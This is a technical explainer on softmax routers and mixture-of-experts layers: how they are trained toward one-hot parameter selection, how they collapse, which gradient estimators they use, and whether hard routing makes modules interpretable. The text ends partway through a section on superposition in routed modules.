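# Does selecting parameters with a softmax router make neural networks interpretable?

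## What is a softmax router that selects parameters?

A softmax router is a small trainable part of a neural network. For each input, it scores several alternative sets of parameters and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. When nearly all the weight falls on one set, the network effectively uses only that set. Engineers use routers mainly to reduce the computation needed to run very large models. Some researchers also hope that a network using only one part for each input might be easier to understand than one that uses all its parts at once.

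A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using its own parameters, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes on a new list. These intermediate lists are called hidden states, and each number in them is the activation of a neuron. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. An ordinary network uses all its parameters on every input. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, note that the capabilities of such a network become distributed across its parameters in a self-organising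 way, so there is no obvious place to look for the part that recognises dogs, for example.

### From scores to a choice

Take one layer and give it K complete groups of weights, θ_1 to θ_K, where it would normally have one. Each group is a parameter set. A layer that needs 1,000 weights and has four parameter sets therefore stores 4,000. The calculation that the layer performs with one of the sets, f(u, θ_k) for a hidden state u, is a module: a part of the network that can work separately from the rest. (A fixed group of neurons in an ordinary network can count as a module too.)

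The router reads the input x, which is usually a hidden state but can include side information such as a task label. It computes one score per parameter set, z_1(x) to z_K(x), often with a single matrix multiplication. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights:

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The number τ is the temperature, and lowering it shifts weight towards the set with the highest score. Suppose three parameter sets receive the scores 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.25 they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. A one-hot choice has weights of exactly 1, 0 and 0, which a softmax cannot produce from finite scores because an exponential is never zero. A network therefore needs an extra step, such as keeping only the largest weight, or a training penalty on spread-out weights that brings them close enough to one-hot.

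Published designs use the router's weights in three different ways, and a small example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has a single parameter w and computes max(0, w·u). The router gives a weight of 0.6 to the parameter set w = 2 and 0.4 to the parameter set w = −2. The input u is 1.

| Operation | What the layer computes | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use only the winning set | f(u, θ_m), where m has the largest weight | 2 |
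| Average the sets' outputs | Σ_k p_k f(u, θ_k) | 1.2 |
| Average the sets themselves | f(u, Σ_k p_k θ_k) | 0.4 |

All three operations give the same result when the router makes a one-hot choice. When the router spreads its weight across several modules, the results can differ, and so does the meaning of "the module that handled this input". Averaging the outputs requires running every module, whereas averaging the parameters creates a temporary module that runs in place of the originals and may behave unlike any of them.

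The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Muqeeth and colleagues, who propose averaging the parameters, count the arithmetic operations for modules made of two dense layers. With eight modules and an input of 128 tokens, averaging the outputs takes eight times as much computation as running one module. By their formula, averaging the parameters takes only about 3 per cent more than running one, provided that the whole input shares one blend. This advantage disappears if every token needs its own blend. Using only the winner takes the least computation, but it is awkward to train because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner, and so the output, unchanged.

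### Where the choice happens

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of networks built from separable parts, distinguishes routers by how much of the network one decision covers. A single decision can select the parameters of the whole network, or each layer can have its own decision. With a decision per layer, the number of possible routes grows quickly. For example, four parameter sets in each of six layers allow 4,096 routes. In language models the router usually decides again for every token, so a sentence of 100 tokens passing through those six layers produces 600 decisions. A person can't take in that many decisions at a glance, as they could with an image classifier that makes one decision per picture.

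All these designs are types of mixture of experts (MoE), and their modules are called experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the standard form in language models, which modifies the transformer, the architecture behind most such models. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and the MoE version replaces it with several parallel feed-forward networks. For each token, the router keeps the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their weighted outputs. The experts generally share one architecture and differ only in their parameter values, so choosing an expert means choosing a set of parameters. A one-hot parameter selector is therefore a mixture of experts with k = 1.

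Many of the largest current models use a higher k. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists Kimi K2 with 384 routed experts, eight of which are active for each token. Choosing eight experts allows about 11 quadrillion combinations per layer, while choosing one would allow only 384. Results from such models are therefore only indirect evidence about one-hot selection.

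### Entropy, collapse and specialisation

Entropy can measure both how decisive a router is and whether it uses all its modules, which are separate properties. The entropy of a set of weights p_k is −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Per-input entropy applies this formula to the weights for one input. It is zero for a one-hot choice and 1.58 bits for three equal weights. In the earlier example it is 1.20 bits at τ = 1 and 0.13 bits at τ = 0.25. Usage entropy applies the formula to the average weights over many inputs. It is 2 bits if four modules each take a quarter of the inputs, and zero if one module takes them all.

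A router can score perfectly on decisiveness by choosing the same module every time, a failure called collapse. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) explains that collapse tends to reinforce itself because the modules the router favours get more training and improve, which makes the router favour them more. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) illustrates collapse with data points scattered along two lines. Ideally, a different module would learn each line. But if one module starts closer to the data than the others, the router keeps selecting it, and it settles on a compromise that fits neither line well.

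The usual remedy is load balancing, which trains the router to spread inputs evenly across the experts. It typically adds a penalty that grows when the load is uneven, such as when one expert out of eight receives half the tokens. Balancing keeps machines from being idle while others finish. But as Li warns, an even load does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation, since assigning inputs at random would also balance the load.

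Specialisation is the degree to which a module is used for, or needed by, a particular kind of input. The mutual information between the chosen module and the input's class measures use, but not need. It is the amount by which knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the module, calculated as the entropy of the module choice minus the entropy that remains once the class is known. Suppose a collection of photographs is half cats and half cars, and there are two modules, A and B. The mutual information is 1 bit if every cat goes to A and every car to B, and zero if both classes split evenly between the modules.

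Ablation tests the "needed by" half. The experimenter switches module A off and checks what the network can no longer do. If accuracy on cats falls and accuracy on cars holds steady, the network needed A for cats. Module A might receive every cat and still not be needed for cats, because module B would have classified them equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, treats ablation as a test of whether a part is necessary for a behaviour. Testing whether the part is sufficient takes a different experiment.

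### Where the design came from

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes several small networks, called experts, trained together with a softmax "gating network", the ancestor of today's routers. The researchers wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other inside a single network. When the error was measured only on the blend of all the outputs, the experts learned to correct one another, and many of them contributed to each case. The researchers therefore changed the error measure so that each expert had to produce the whole answer itself, and the system then tended to use one expert per case. They tested it on telling apart four vowels, spoken by 75 people, from two acoustic measurements. In the run they describe, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels and two others shared the second pair. With four or eight experts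 available, only two or three stayed in use. The researchers could draw what every expert had learned because the experts were about as simple as a module can be, each able only to place a straight line on a two-dimensional chart.

*Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017) also addressed interference, using a router that selects a single "function block", applies it, and uses the result to select the next. The router learns through trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning), while the blocks learn in the ordinary way. The combination beat standard methods for learning several image-classification tasks together. The work that led to today's large models instead aimed to let a model store more without a matching rise in computation. For this purpose, Shazeer and colleagues used up to thousands of experts and as many as 137 billion parameters. *Switch Transformers*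 (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) then cut the number of active experts to one per token for simplicity and speed, with a nearly one-hot choice of parameters as a by-product.

### Which module ran, and what it does

People hope such modules will be readable because neurons in ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. A monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one concept, such as the colour blue, would be easy to interpret. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

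A leading explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines as representing more features than the network has neurons, using overlapping combinations of neurons. A feature here is whatever in the hidden state corresponds to a concept. For example, two neurons can represent three features. If the neurons are the axes of a flat chart, the features are three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, measuring the hidden state along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and replacing negative values with zero recovers the feature perfectly. When two are active at once, the measurement for each is only half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but each neuron now takes part in more than one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found monosemantic and polysemantic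 neurons side by side in the same layer of small trained networks.

One response is to untangle the features after training with a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder converts a hidden state into a much longer list in which few entries are active, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list. For example, a hidden state of 1,000 numbers might become a list of 16,000 entries with 40 active, one of which responds to French text. A router is an attempt to build the separation into the network from the start.

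This report examines the claim, made in stronger and weaker forms, that pushing a router towards one-hot choices produces modules that people can read. Ronak Mehta's blog post *interpretable by design constraint sets with disjoint limit* argues geometrically, about weights in general, that at a one-hot point everything else is off, so there is only one contribution to interpret. Pfeiffer and colleagues make the weaker claim that hard choices help modules to specialise, but a specialised module may still be hard to read. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, write that plots of routing decisions almost always give valuable insight into a network's predictions. They add that how far the specialisation matches anything people would recognise is an open problem, and that answering it will take new benchmarks and measures.

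Much of the disagreement is about what counts as interpreting a module. With a one-hot router, we can see which module processed each photograph. Suppose that module 3 receives nearly all the photographs of dogs. It may detect dogs, it may respond to the grass that is common in such photographs, or it may perform much the same calculation as the other modules and differ only in the inputs it receives. The routing record is identical in all three cases. θ_3 is still a block of weights, possibly millions, and the neurons it drives can be as polysemantic as those of a network with no router.

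## How is a router trained to choose only one parameter set?

At the start of training, the router's scores and the modules it chooses between are arbitrary. Training has to make the router choose decisively for each input while keeping all the modules in use, and entropy penalties encourage both. It also has to make the choices good, which is harder because picking a single module blocks the gradient that a network normally learns from. Engineers either approximate this gradient or avoid picking a single module by blending the modules' parameters.

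### Two entropy terms

Let X be an input picked at random from the training data and Z the module that the router picks for it. The router's weight p_k(x) is the probability that input x goes to module k. H(Z|X) is the per-input entropy averaged over all inputs, and H(Z) is the usage entropy, the entropy of the average weights p̄_1 to p̄_K.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures the network's errors on its task. A designer who wants decisive routing and even use adds the two entropies to the loss with opposite signs:

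loss = task loss + λ (H(Z|X) − H(Z))

The constant λ sets the weight of the routing terms relative to the task loss. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) train an image classifier with a loss of this form in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*.

The bracket is the mutual information between the input and the module, I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), with its sign reversed. Minimising H(Z|X) and maximising H(Z) together therefore maximises I(X;Z). Written out in full, I(X;Z) is the average over all inputs of

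Σ_k p_k(x) log( p_k(x) / p̄_k )

Splitting the logarithm recovers the two entropies. The parts with log p_k(x) average to −H(Z|X), and the parts with −log p̄_k average to −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k, which is H(Z). This form also shows what the objective rewards, namely inputs whose weights differ from the overall average. With four modules, the extreme cases look like this (in bits):

| What the router does | Per-input entropy | Usage entropy | Mutual information |
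| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives every module equal weight on every input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sends every input to module 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits each input between two modules, with all four equally used | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sends each input to one module, with all four equally used | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If training penalises only per-input entropy, the collapsed router that sends everything to module 2 does as well as the router that divides the inputs evenly. It is also easier to reach, because training only has to raise one module's score for all inputs. Clustering researchers knew about this problem before router designers did. *Deep clustering* (2018) notes that minimising the conditional entropy alone gives degenerate groupings and that maximising the usage entropy avoids them. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) traces the combined objective through a 2010 method, Regularized Information Maximization,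 to work by Bridle and colleagues in 1991.

*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) reports the collapse in a large model. LIMoE processes both images and text and sends each token to one expert. Every expert has a fixed capacity, and the layer skips any tokens beyond it. The training data held 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. An older balancing penalty ignored the difference between the two, so the router could come within 0.5 per cent of the penalty's minimum by balancing the image tokens perfectly and leaving all the text unprocessed. Penalising the per-input entropy of text tokens made the router decisive, but in the layer plotted in the paper it sent all the text to a single expert, and even more text went unprocessed. Adding the usage entropy, computed separately for text, fixed this.

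Their usage penalty switches off once the entropy passes log S, the entropy of S equally used experts. With S = 4, for instance, text must use the equivalent of at least four experts, but not necessarily all 32. Calculating the penalty separately for text also matters, because how evenly the experts are used depends on which inputs are averaged. If a training batch contained only dogs, a penalty computed on that batch would push the router to divide the dogs among all the modules.

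Many mixture-of-experts models replace the usage entropy with a different balancing penalty. With E experts, it is E Σ_i f_i p̄_i, where f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and p̄_i is that expert's average weight. For four experts with one active per token, it equals 1 when use is even, 2 when two experts split the tokens evenly, and 4 when one expert takes them all. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026) shows that this penalty closely tracks a quantity related to the usage entropy as long as the fractions f_i stay near the average weights p̄_i. It also proves that H(Z|X) is zero when a layer keeps only the top expert. The mutual information then equals the usage entropy, so the only remaining task is to balance usage.

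That result shows why I(X;Z) is a weak guide to meaning. Any fixed rule that divides the inputs evenly reaches the maximum, even a meaningless one. Suppose the router sends bright photographs from the earlier collection of cats and cars to module A and dark ones to module B, and each module receives half the cats and half the cars. The mutual information between photograph and module is 1 bit, the most that two modules allow, but the mutual information between class and module is zero. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) gives an extreme case with data points in three well-separated clouds. When the method could assign each point to a group individually, maximising mutual information produced groups that matched none of the clouds. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) likewise criticises the objective because it can spread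 points evenly over the groups however close together the points lie. A real router has less freedom. If it computes its scores with one matrix multiplication, it can only divide the space of hidden states along flat boundaries, so similar inputs usually go to the same module. The task loss, unlike the entropy terms, also encourages useful divisions.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The gradient of the per-input penalty determines how the penalty changes the scores during training. It is the rate at which the entropy changes as each score rises, and training moves every score a small step against it. We use natural logarithms to keep the algebra short, so entropies here are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and we set the temperature to 1.

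Raising the score z_j changes every weight, because the weights must still sum to one. The weight p_j changes at the rate p_j(1 − p_j), and every other weight p_k at the rate −p_k p_j. Feeding these rates into H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k and collecting terms gives

dH/dz_j = −p_j (ln p_j + H)

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula step by step for a classifier's predictions instead of a router's choices. Since training subtracts the gradient, the penalty raises the score of any module whose weight is above e^(−H) and lowers the other scores.

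If four modules have scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, their softmax weights are about 0.71 for the first and 0.096 for each of the others. The entropy is about 0.92 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four equal weights, and e^(−0.92) is 0.40. The gradient of the entropy is −0.41 with respect to the first score and +0.14 with respect to each of the others, so gradient descent on the entropy raises the first score and lowers the rest. One step of size 1 raises the first module's weight to 0.81.

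The strength of the push depends on how large the lead already is:

| Leader's score (others at 0) | Leader's weight | Entropy (nats) | Upward push on the leader's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |

At a perfect tie there is no push, but any slight difference between the scores will grow. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (2021) confirms that equal weights are the unique maximum of the entropy and that one-hot weights are its minima. If training adjusted the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, a small lead would grow by about 2.5 per cent per step and double roughly every 28 steps. The push peaks at a lead of about 2 and then fades as the weights approach one-hot.

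The penalty therefore amplifies an early lead and then makes it hard to reverse. Its formula has no term for what the input shows or how well the leading module handles it, and early in training the lead may come only from the random starting values. The task loss can still overturn a bad lead while it is modest, but near one-hot its influence also fades, because it reaches the scores through the same softmax. The leader's weight responds to its own score at the rate p(1 − p), which falls from 0.21 at a lead of 2 to 0.00014 at a lead of 10, a factor of about 1,500. If the weights become nearly one-hot before the modules have learned anything, the selection is arbitrary and training has lost most of its ability to change it.

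Adding the usage term changes the direction of the push. With both entropies in the loss at equal strength, the upward push on z_j for one input is proportional to

p_j ( ln(p_j / p̄_j) − D )

where D is that input's own contribution to I(X;Z), the sum given above. What counts now is the module's weight on this input relative to its average weight. Suppose the input still has weights 0.71, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.096, but the leading module is overused and averages 0.85 across all inputs, with 0.05 for each of the others. The push on the leader is now −0.17, and each of the others gets +0.06. The combined terms send this input away from the popular module because the input was less inclined towards it than most. If all inputs have identical weights, both the logarithm and D are zero and the push disappears. The two terms together amplify differences between inputs, whichever differences happen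 to be there first.

An entropy penalty may not be necessary to make a router choose only one parameter set. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a softmax mixes several trainable vectors, as in a transformer's attention layers. Under an ordinary classification loss with no entropy term, the softmax weights converge to one-hot. The model isn't a router, but the finding means that experimenters who attribute decisive routing to the entropy penalty should also train a network without it.

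Collapse has causes besides the penalty. One, described in the previous section, is that favoured modules get more training and so become more favoured. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) adds a reason why the pairing between router and expert becomes harder to change. In a common design, the router stores one vector per expert and scores a token by how well its hidden state lines up with that vector. When a token is sent to an expert, the training update adds multiples of the token's hidden state to both the expert's router vector and the weights of the expert's first layer. Over time, both accumulate weighted sums of the same inputs, so the paper predicts that they will come to point in similar directions. Rosenbaum and colleagues also attribute collapse to stale estimates. A module may improve through training on other inputs, but a router that has stopped trying it on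 one kind of input keeps using its old, low estimate of how well the module handles that kind.

They describe the early phase as a chicken-and-egg problem. The router can't choose well among untrained modules, and the modules don't diverge until the router consistently sends them different inputs. Some of their networks never got past this stage and stayed at chance performance, and slowing the router's learning helped. However, Ruder and colleagues' survey of modular networks reports successes with both slower and faster router learning. A fast router groups the tasks before the modules adapt, while a slow one gives the modules time to diverge first. Other remedies in the survey include choosing modules at random for an initial period and giving the router a task label instead of the raw input.

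### Learning through a hard choice

An ordinary network learns by backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter. With a hard choice, a small change in the router's scores usually doesn't change which parameter set is chosen, so the gradient of the task loss with respect to the router's parameters is zero. The entropy terms still have gradients because they depend on the softmax weights before the choice, but those gradients carry no information about the task.

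The simplest fix is to multiply the selected parameter set's output by its softmax weight, so that the layer returns p_m f(u, θ_m). Switch Transformers do this. Training then raises the selected set's score if giving its output more weight would have reduced the loss, and lowers it otherwise. Because all the scores share the softmax, the others move in the opposite direction, in proportion to their current weights. So when the selected set's score falls, every other score rises, including those of sets that would have done worse.

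Many mixture-of-experts layers rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one, which can remove even that signal. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the resulting gradient. A selected expert's score rises if its output helps more than the weighted average of the selected outputs, and an unselected expert's score gets no gradient. When only one expert is selected, its output is that average, so the difference is always zero and the task loss gives the router no gradient. The unselected experts' own parameters also get no update from that token, although other tokens may still train them.

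**Straight-through estimates** use the hard choice to compute the output, but compute gradients as if the layer had used the soft weights. In code, the multiplier for a module is its hard weight plus its soft weight minus a frozen copy of the soft weight. The two soft terms cancel in the output, but only the unfrozen one has a gradient. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a one-trillion-parameter model that trains its routers this way, with eight experts active per token. Every expert's score gets an update on every token, but the updates use outputs from only the eight experts that ran.

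A variant called DenseMixer runs all the experts during training so that it can estimate the merit of each one. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), it does this by multiplying each expert's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this more precise than updating through the selected experts alone. Running every expert takes more computation during training, but afterwards the model runs only the selected ones.

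Even with every output available, the estimate can raise the score of a worse module. Suppose the correct output is 1, the loss is the squared error, module A ran and produced 0, and module B would have produced 3. The loss is 1, and its gradient at A's output is −2, so a slightly larger output would reduce the loss. The estimate is −2 × 3 = −6 for B and 0 for A, which makes B appear much better, so B's score rises. But switching to B would raise the loss from 1 to 4. The estimate is wrong because the gradient only describes small changes around the current output, and switching modules changes the output from 0 to 3.

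In **Gumbel-softmax**, the router adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight before taking the softmax. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so module k has the highest noisy value with probability exactly p_k. In the example with scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first module has the highest value about 71 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 10 per cent. Since the noise is added, the gradient can pass through the softmax as usual. Designers typically start at a high temperature, where the noisy weights are spread out, and lower it until the weights are nearly one-hot. With a straight-through step, the layer runs only the module with the highest noisy weight.

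**Reinforcement learning** can also train the router. The router samples a module, and training makes that choice more likely if the reward, usually the negative of the loss, is higher than expected. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the scores in proportion to (r − b) times the gradient of ln p_m, where r is the reward and b is a running estimate of the expected reward. If the router in our example samples the second module and the reward is 1 higher than expected, the second score rises by 0.90, the highest score falls by 0.71, and the other two fall by 0.10 each. The update is correct on average, but a single lucky or unlucky result can change the scores a lot.

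Rosenbaum and colleagues measured this trade-off on artificial problems where they could compute the true gradient. The Gumbel estimates varied much less from sample to sample than those of REINFORCE, but they were systematically off, and their average squared error was larger. In actual networks, tested on image classification and a language task, the most reliable method was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates each module's value and picks the highest, except for an occasional random choice. The researchers' explanation is that trying a module also trains it, so an input sent to the wrong module as an experiment changes that module's weights and interferes with what it had learned.

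All these results came from routers that received a task label. When a single router received only the hidden states, performance was close to chance. Giving each layer its own router helped, but most methods that adjust probabilities directly, such as REINFORCE, became stable only by collapsing. Q-learning and a close relative kept their choices varied, but their final performance was about 30 per cent below that of networks with task labels.

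### Blending parameters instead of choosing

One way to avoid the problems caused by a hard choice is to keep the choice soft. Averaging the modules' outputs and averaging their parameters both give an exact gradient, and averaging the parameters takes much less computation when a whole input uses the same blend of parameters. But the two methods can produce different outputs, as the first section's example showed, and the difference can be severe.

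Averaging the parameters of two working modules can cancel them out. Suppose each module is a single ReLU unit, which computes max(0, w·x), and one has weight 1 while the other has weight −1. With equal routing weights, the average of their outputs is |x|/2, which responds to both positive and negative inputs. The average of their parameters is 0, so the blended unit outputs 0 for every x. Under the usual convention that a ReLU's derivative at zero is 0, no gradient reaches the router or the modules, so gradient descent can't move them away from this point.

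The two kinds of average get closer as the router puts more weight on one module. If the first module has a routing weight p of at least 0.5, they differ by (1 − p)|x|, which is half of |x| at p = 0.5, a tenth at p = 0.9 and zero when the routing is one-hot (p = 1). Without the ReLU, the modules would be linear and the two averages would be equal at every p.

In a network that blends parameters, reading θ_3 shows what module 3 would compute if it ran alone. This describes the network's behaviour only where the routing weights are close to one-hot. That is a reason to use a one-hot penalty in such networks, regardless of whether it helps the modules specialise.

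Muqeeth and colleagues named their version of this design SMEAR, for Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing. In 2023 they tested it on small modules added to two existing networks, whose own weights they mostly froze. One was T5, a language model, with eight experts in each of 60 places, trained on eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE collection. The other was ResNet18, an image classifier, with six experts in each of eight places. It was trained on the DomainNet collection to recognise 345 kinds of object in six styles of picture, such as photographs, paintings and quick sketches. Each router was a single matrix followed by a softmax and made one decision per example.

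The researchers compared SMEAR with learned hard routing and with fixed rules. Tag routing assigns an expert to each dataset or picture style by hand. Hash routing assigns each example a random expert once and then keeps to it. The scores are averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | T5 on GLUE | ResNet18 on DomainNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMEAR (average the parameters) | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| Average the outputs | 81.7 | 62.9 |
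| Tag routing | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Hash routing | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Winner only, output scaled by its weight | 78.2 | 60.0 |
| REINFORCE | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| DSelect-k (entropy penalty) | unstable | 59.3 |
| One expert, same computation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| One expert, same number of parameters | 80.2 | 60.8 |

SMEAR beat every form of learned hard routing while running at almost the same speed. On the image task, it led in all six picture styles. Its lead on language is less reliable than the averages suggest. Nearly all of it comes from CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, on which SMEAR scored 33.8, against 14.1 for REINFORCE and 2.0 for the winner-only method. Without CoLA, SMEAR averages 86.4 and REINFORCE 86.6. In a single-run comparison, randomly disabling a tenth of the experts during training raised SMEAR's language score from 80.2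 to 83.1 but lowered REINFORCE's, so the researchers used this technique for SMEAR but not for REINFORCE. When neither method used it, their scores were 0.4 points apart.

Hash routing did far worse than using one expert for everything, even though it comes close to the maximum of I(X;Z) by sending each example to a definite expert and spreading the examples roughly evenly. This clearly shows that decisive, balanced routing can be worthless.

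DSelect-k is the method in the table closest to a one-hot entropy penalty. It encodes the choice in a few smooth on–off variables (three are enough for eight experts) and penalises entropy so that the selection is one-hot by the end of training. On DomainNet, DSelect-k, REINFORCE and straight-through Gumbel mostly ended up sending everything to a single expert, except the rough sketches, which got their own. Muqeeth and colleagues attribute the weakness of hard routing to poor gradient estimates, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause because they left load balancing out of all the methods. The datasets differed in size by up to three orders of magnitude, and balancing tended to hurt. According to the gradient formula, routing should collapse under an entropy penalty with no balancing term.

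SMEAR's routers varied in how much they separated the datasets. Of two language-model routers that the researchers picked out, one gave most datasets their own expert, though three datasets about comparing pairs of sentences shared one. The other sent most datasets to the same expert. In the image network, photographs and paintings followed similar routes, and some other styles used all six experts about evenly. Because the researchers averaged the routing weights over each dataset, this even use could mean that every picture blends all the experts, or that each picture uses one expert but the choice varies between pictures. Someone could match a picture to a single expert only in the second case.

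Later work has mostly tried to adapt blending to language models, where every token may need its own blend and the router must not use later text. Lory (2024) computes one blend for each segment of text, using the previous segment. *CAMEx* (2025) replaces the plain average with one that accounts for the curvature of the parameter space. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) criticises soft merging for using weights that ignore how the experts interact, and treats the blend as a bargain between them.

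*IntBMoE* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to hard routing. The network blends its whole pool of experts into a fixed set of composite modules, which do not depend on the input, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router's choice therefore again identifies parameter sets that the network runs. But each module mixes every expert in the pool, with coefficients that can be negative, so a person would need to read the modules rather than the individual experts. The mapping company AMap uses the design to generate recommendations for hundreds of millions of users, and in a live trial it raised a click-through measure by 2.4 per cent.

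## Why might one-hot choices make modules readable, and what would prove it?

One-hot choices might make modules easier to understand because each input goes to exactly one module. The choice identifies the parameters responsible for an output, though someone still has to work out what they do. The choices also divide the inputs into groups, so each module has a narrower task than a network that handles every input. A narrower task should involve fewer features, so training should be less likely to pack several of them into the same neurons.

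### From a single choice to a simpler module

If a layer has four modules of 1,000 weights each, a one-hot choice leaves 3,000 of the 4,000 weights with no effect on the output, so a reader can ignore them. With routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the reader would have to understand two modules and how they combine. One-hot choices reduce the reader's work only in layers with a router, because the other layers use all their weights on every input.

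Dividing the inputs is just as automatic, but the groups mean something only if they follow a pattern in the data. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that they will. It analyses a simplified form of training on data that fall into hidden clusters. When the router picks one expert per input, it eventually sends each input only to experts that have specialised in that input's cluster. Several experts may specialise in the same cluster, so experts and clusters need not match one to one.

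A router that uses a single matrix multiplication has flat boundaries, which also limit how scattered a group can be. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) show in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that the inputs such a router sends to one module form a convex cone. So doubling every number in an input doesn't change its module, and any blend of two inputs that go to module 3 also goes to module 3. This guarantee doesn't hold when two or more modules are active.

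The forum post *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes splitting a large network into a branching structure of small ones, mainly so that each has a narrower job. Each branch would see a simpler subset of the data and should need fewer parameters. The post estimates that, after a few more years of progress, people could understand a module of 500,000 parameters. A hypothetical network of 300 trillion parameters would split into 600 million such modules, far too many to inspect one by one, so the post relies on other simplifications to shrink the network about a thousandfold. It accepts that the modules would still be black boxes, though smaller ones.

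Whether a narrower job reduces superposition depends on how large the modules are. Suppose an ordinary network stores 100 features in 20 neurons, or five features per neuron. Four modules with 25 features and five neurons each still have five features per neuron. If each module instead has 20 neurons, there are only 1.25 features per neuron, but the network is four times as large. In practice, several modules may also need to store the same features, because photographs of dogs and photographs of cats both contain grass, faces and furniture.

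### Corners as fixed points of meaning

Ronak Mehta argues in a blog post that a number inside any neural network has no natural reference points if it can take any value. Whether 7.3 is large, for example, depends on what we compare it with. If the number has to lie between 0 and 1, the two ends provide reference points. In higher dimensions, limits alone are not enough. For example, the vectors of length 1 or less form a ball, and every point on its surface looks like every other. Mehta therefore looks for shapes whose extreme points are separate from one another.

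The simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, is one such shape. A router's softmax weights always lie in it. For three modules it is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). At a corner, only one module contributes. On an edge, one of the three modules is off, which makes interpretation a little easier. The corners are also the longest vectors in the simplex, with length 1, compared with 0.58 for three equal weights. Training could therefore push towards the corners by rewarding length instead of penalising entropy.

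Mehta calls the post a rough exploration and lists several difficulties. The softmax takes more computation than the operations it would replace, and it makes gradients vanish more easily. Applying it repeatedly moves the weights away from one-hot values. At a temperature of 1, (1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) after one application and (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) after two. Adjusting the temperature can counteract this (Mehta describes higher temperatures as more discrete, the reverse of the convention used here). Early experiments suggested that such networks would not be easy to build, and the loss in performance remained unsolved.

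A further difficulty for a router is that the simplex distinguishes its corners from its interior, but not from each other. Renumbering the modules swaps the corners and leaves the shape unchanged, so nothing in the geometry makes corner 3 mean "dog". A reply in the comments under the post similarly concedes that the positions in a middle layer would not correspond to words in the vocabulary by default, and that the designer would have to build in that correspondence.

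### Do routed modules use less superposition?

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on toy networks that compress and then rebuild a list of numbers. Each number represents one feature. It is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the routed version, each expert has its own weights for compressing and rebuilding the list, and a softmax router chooses which experts run. The researchers didn't use an entropy penalty.

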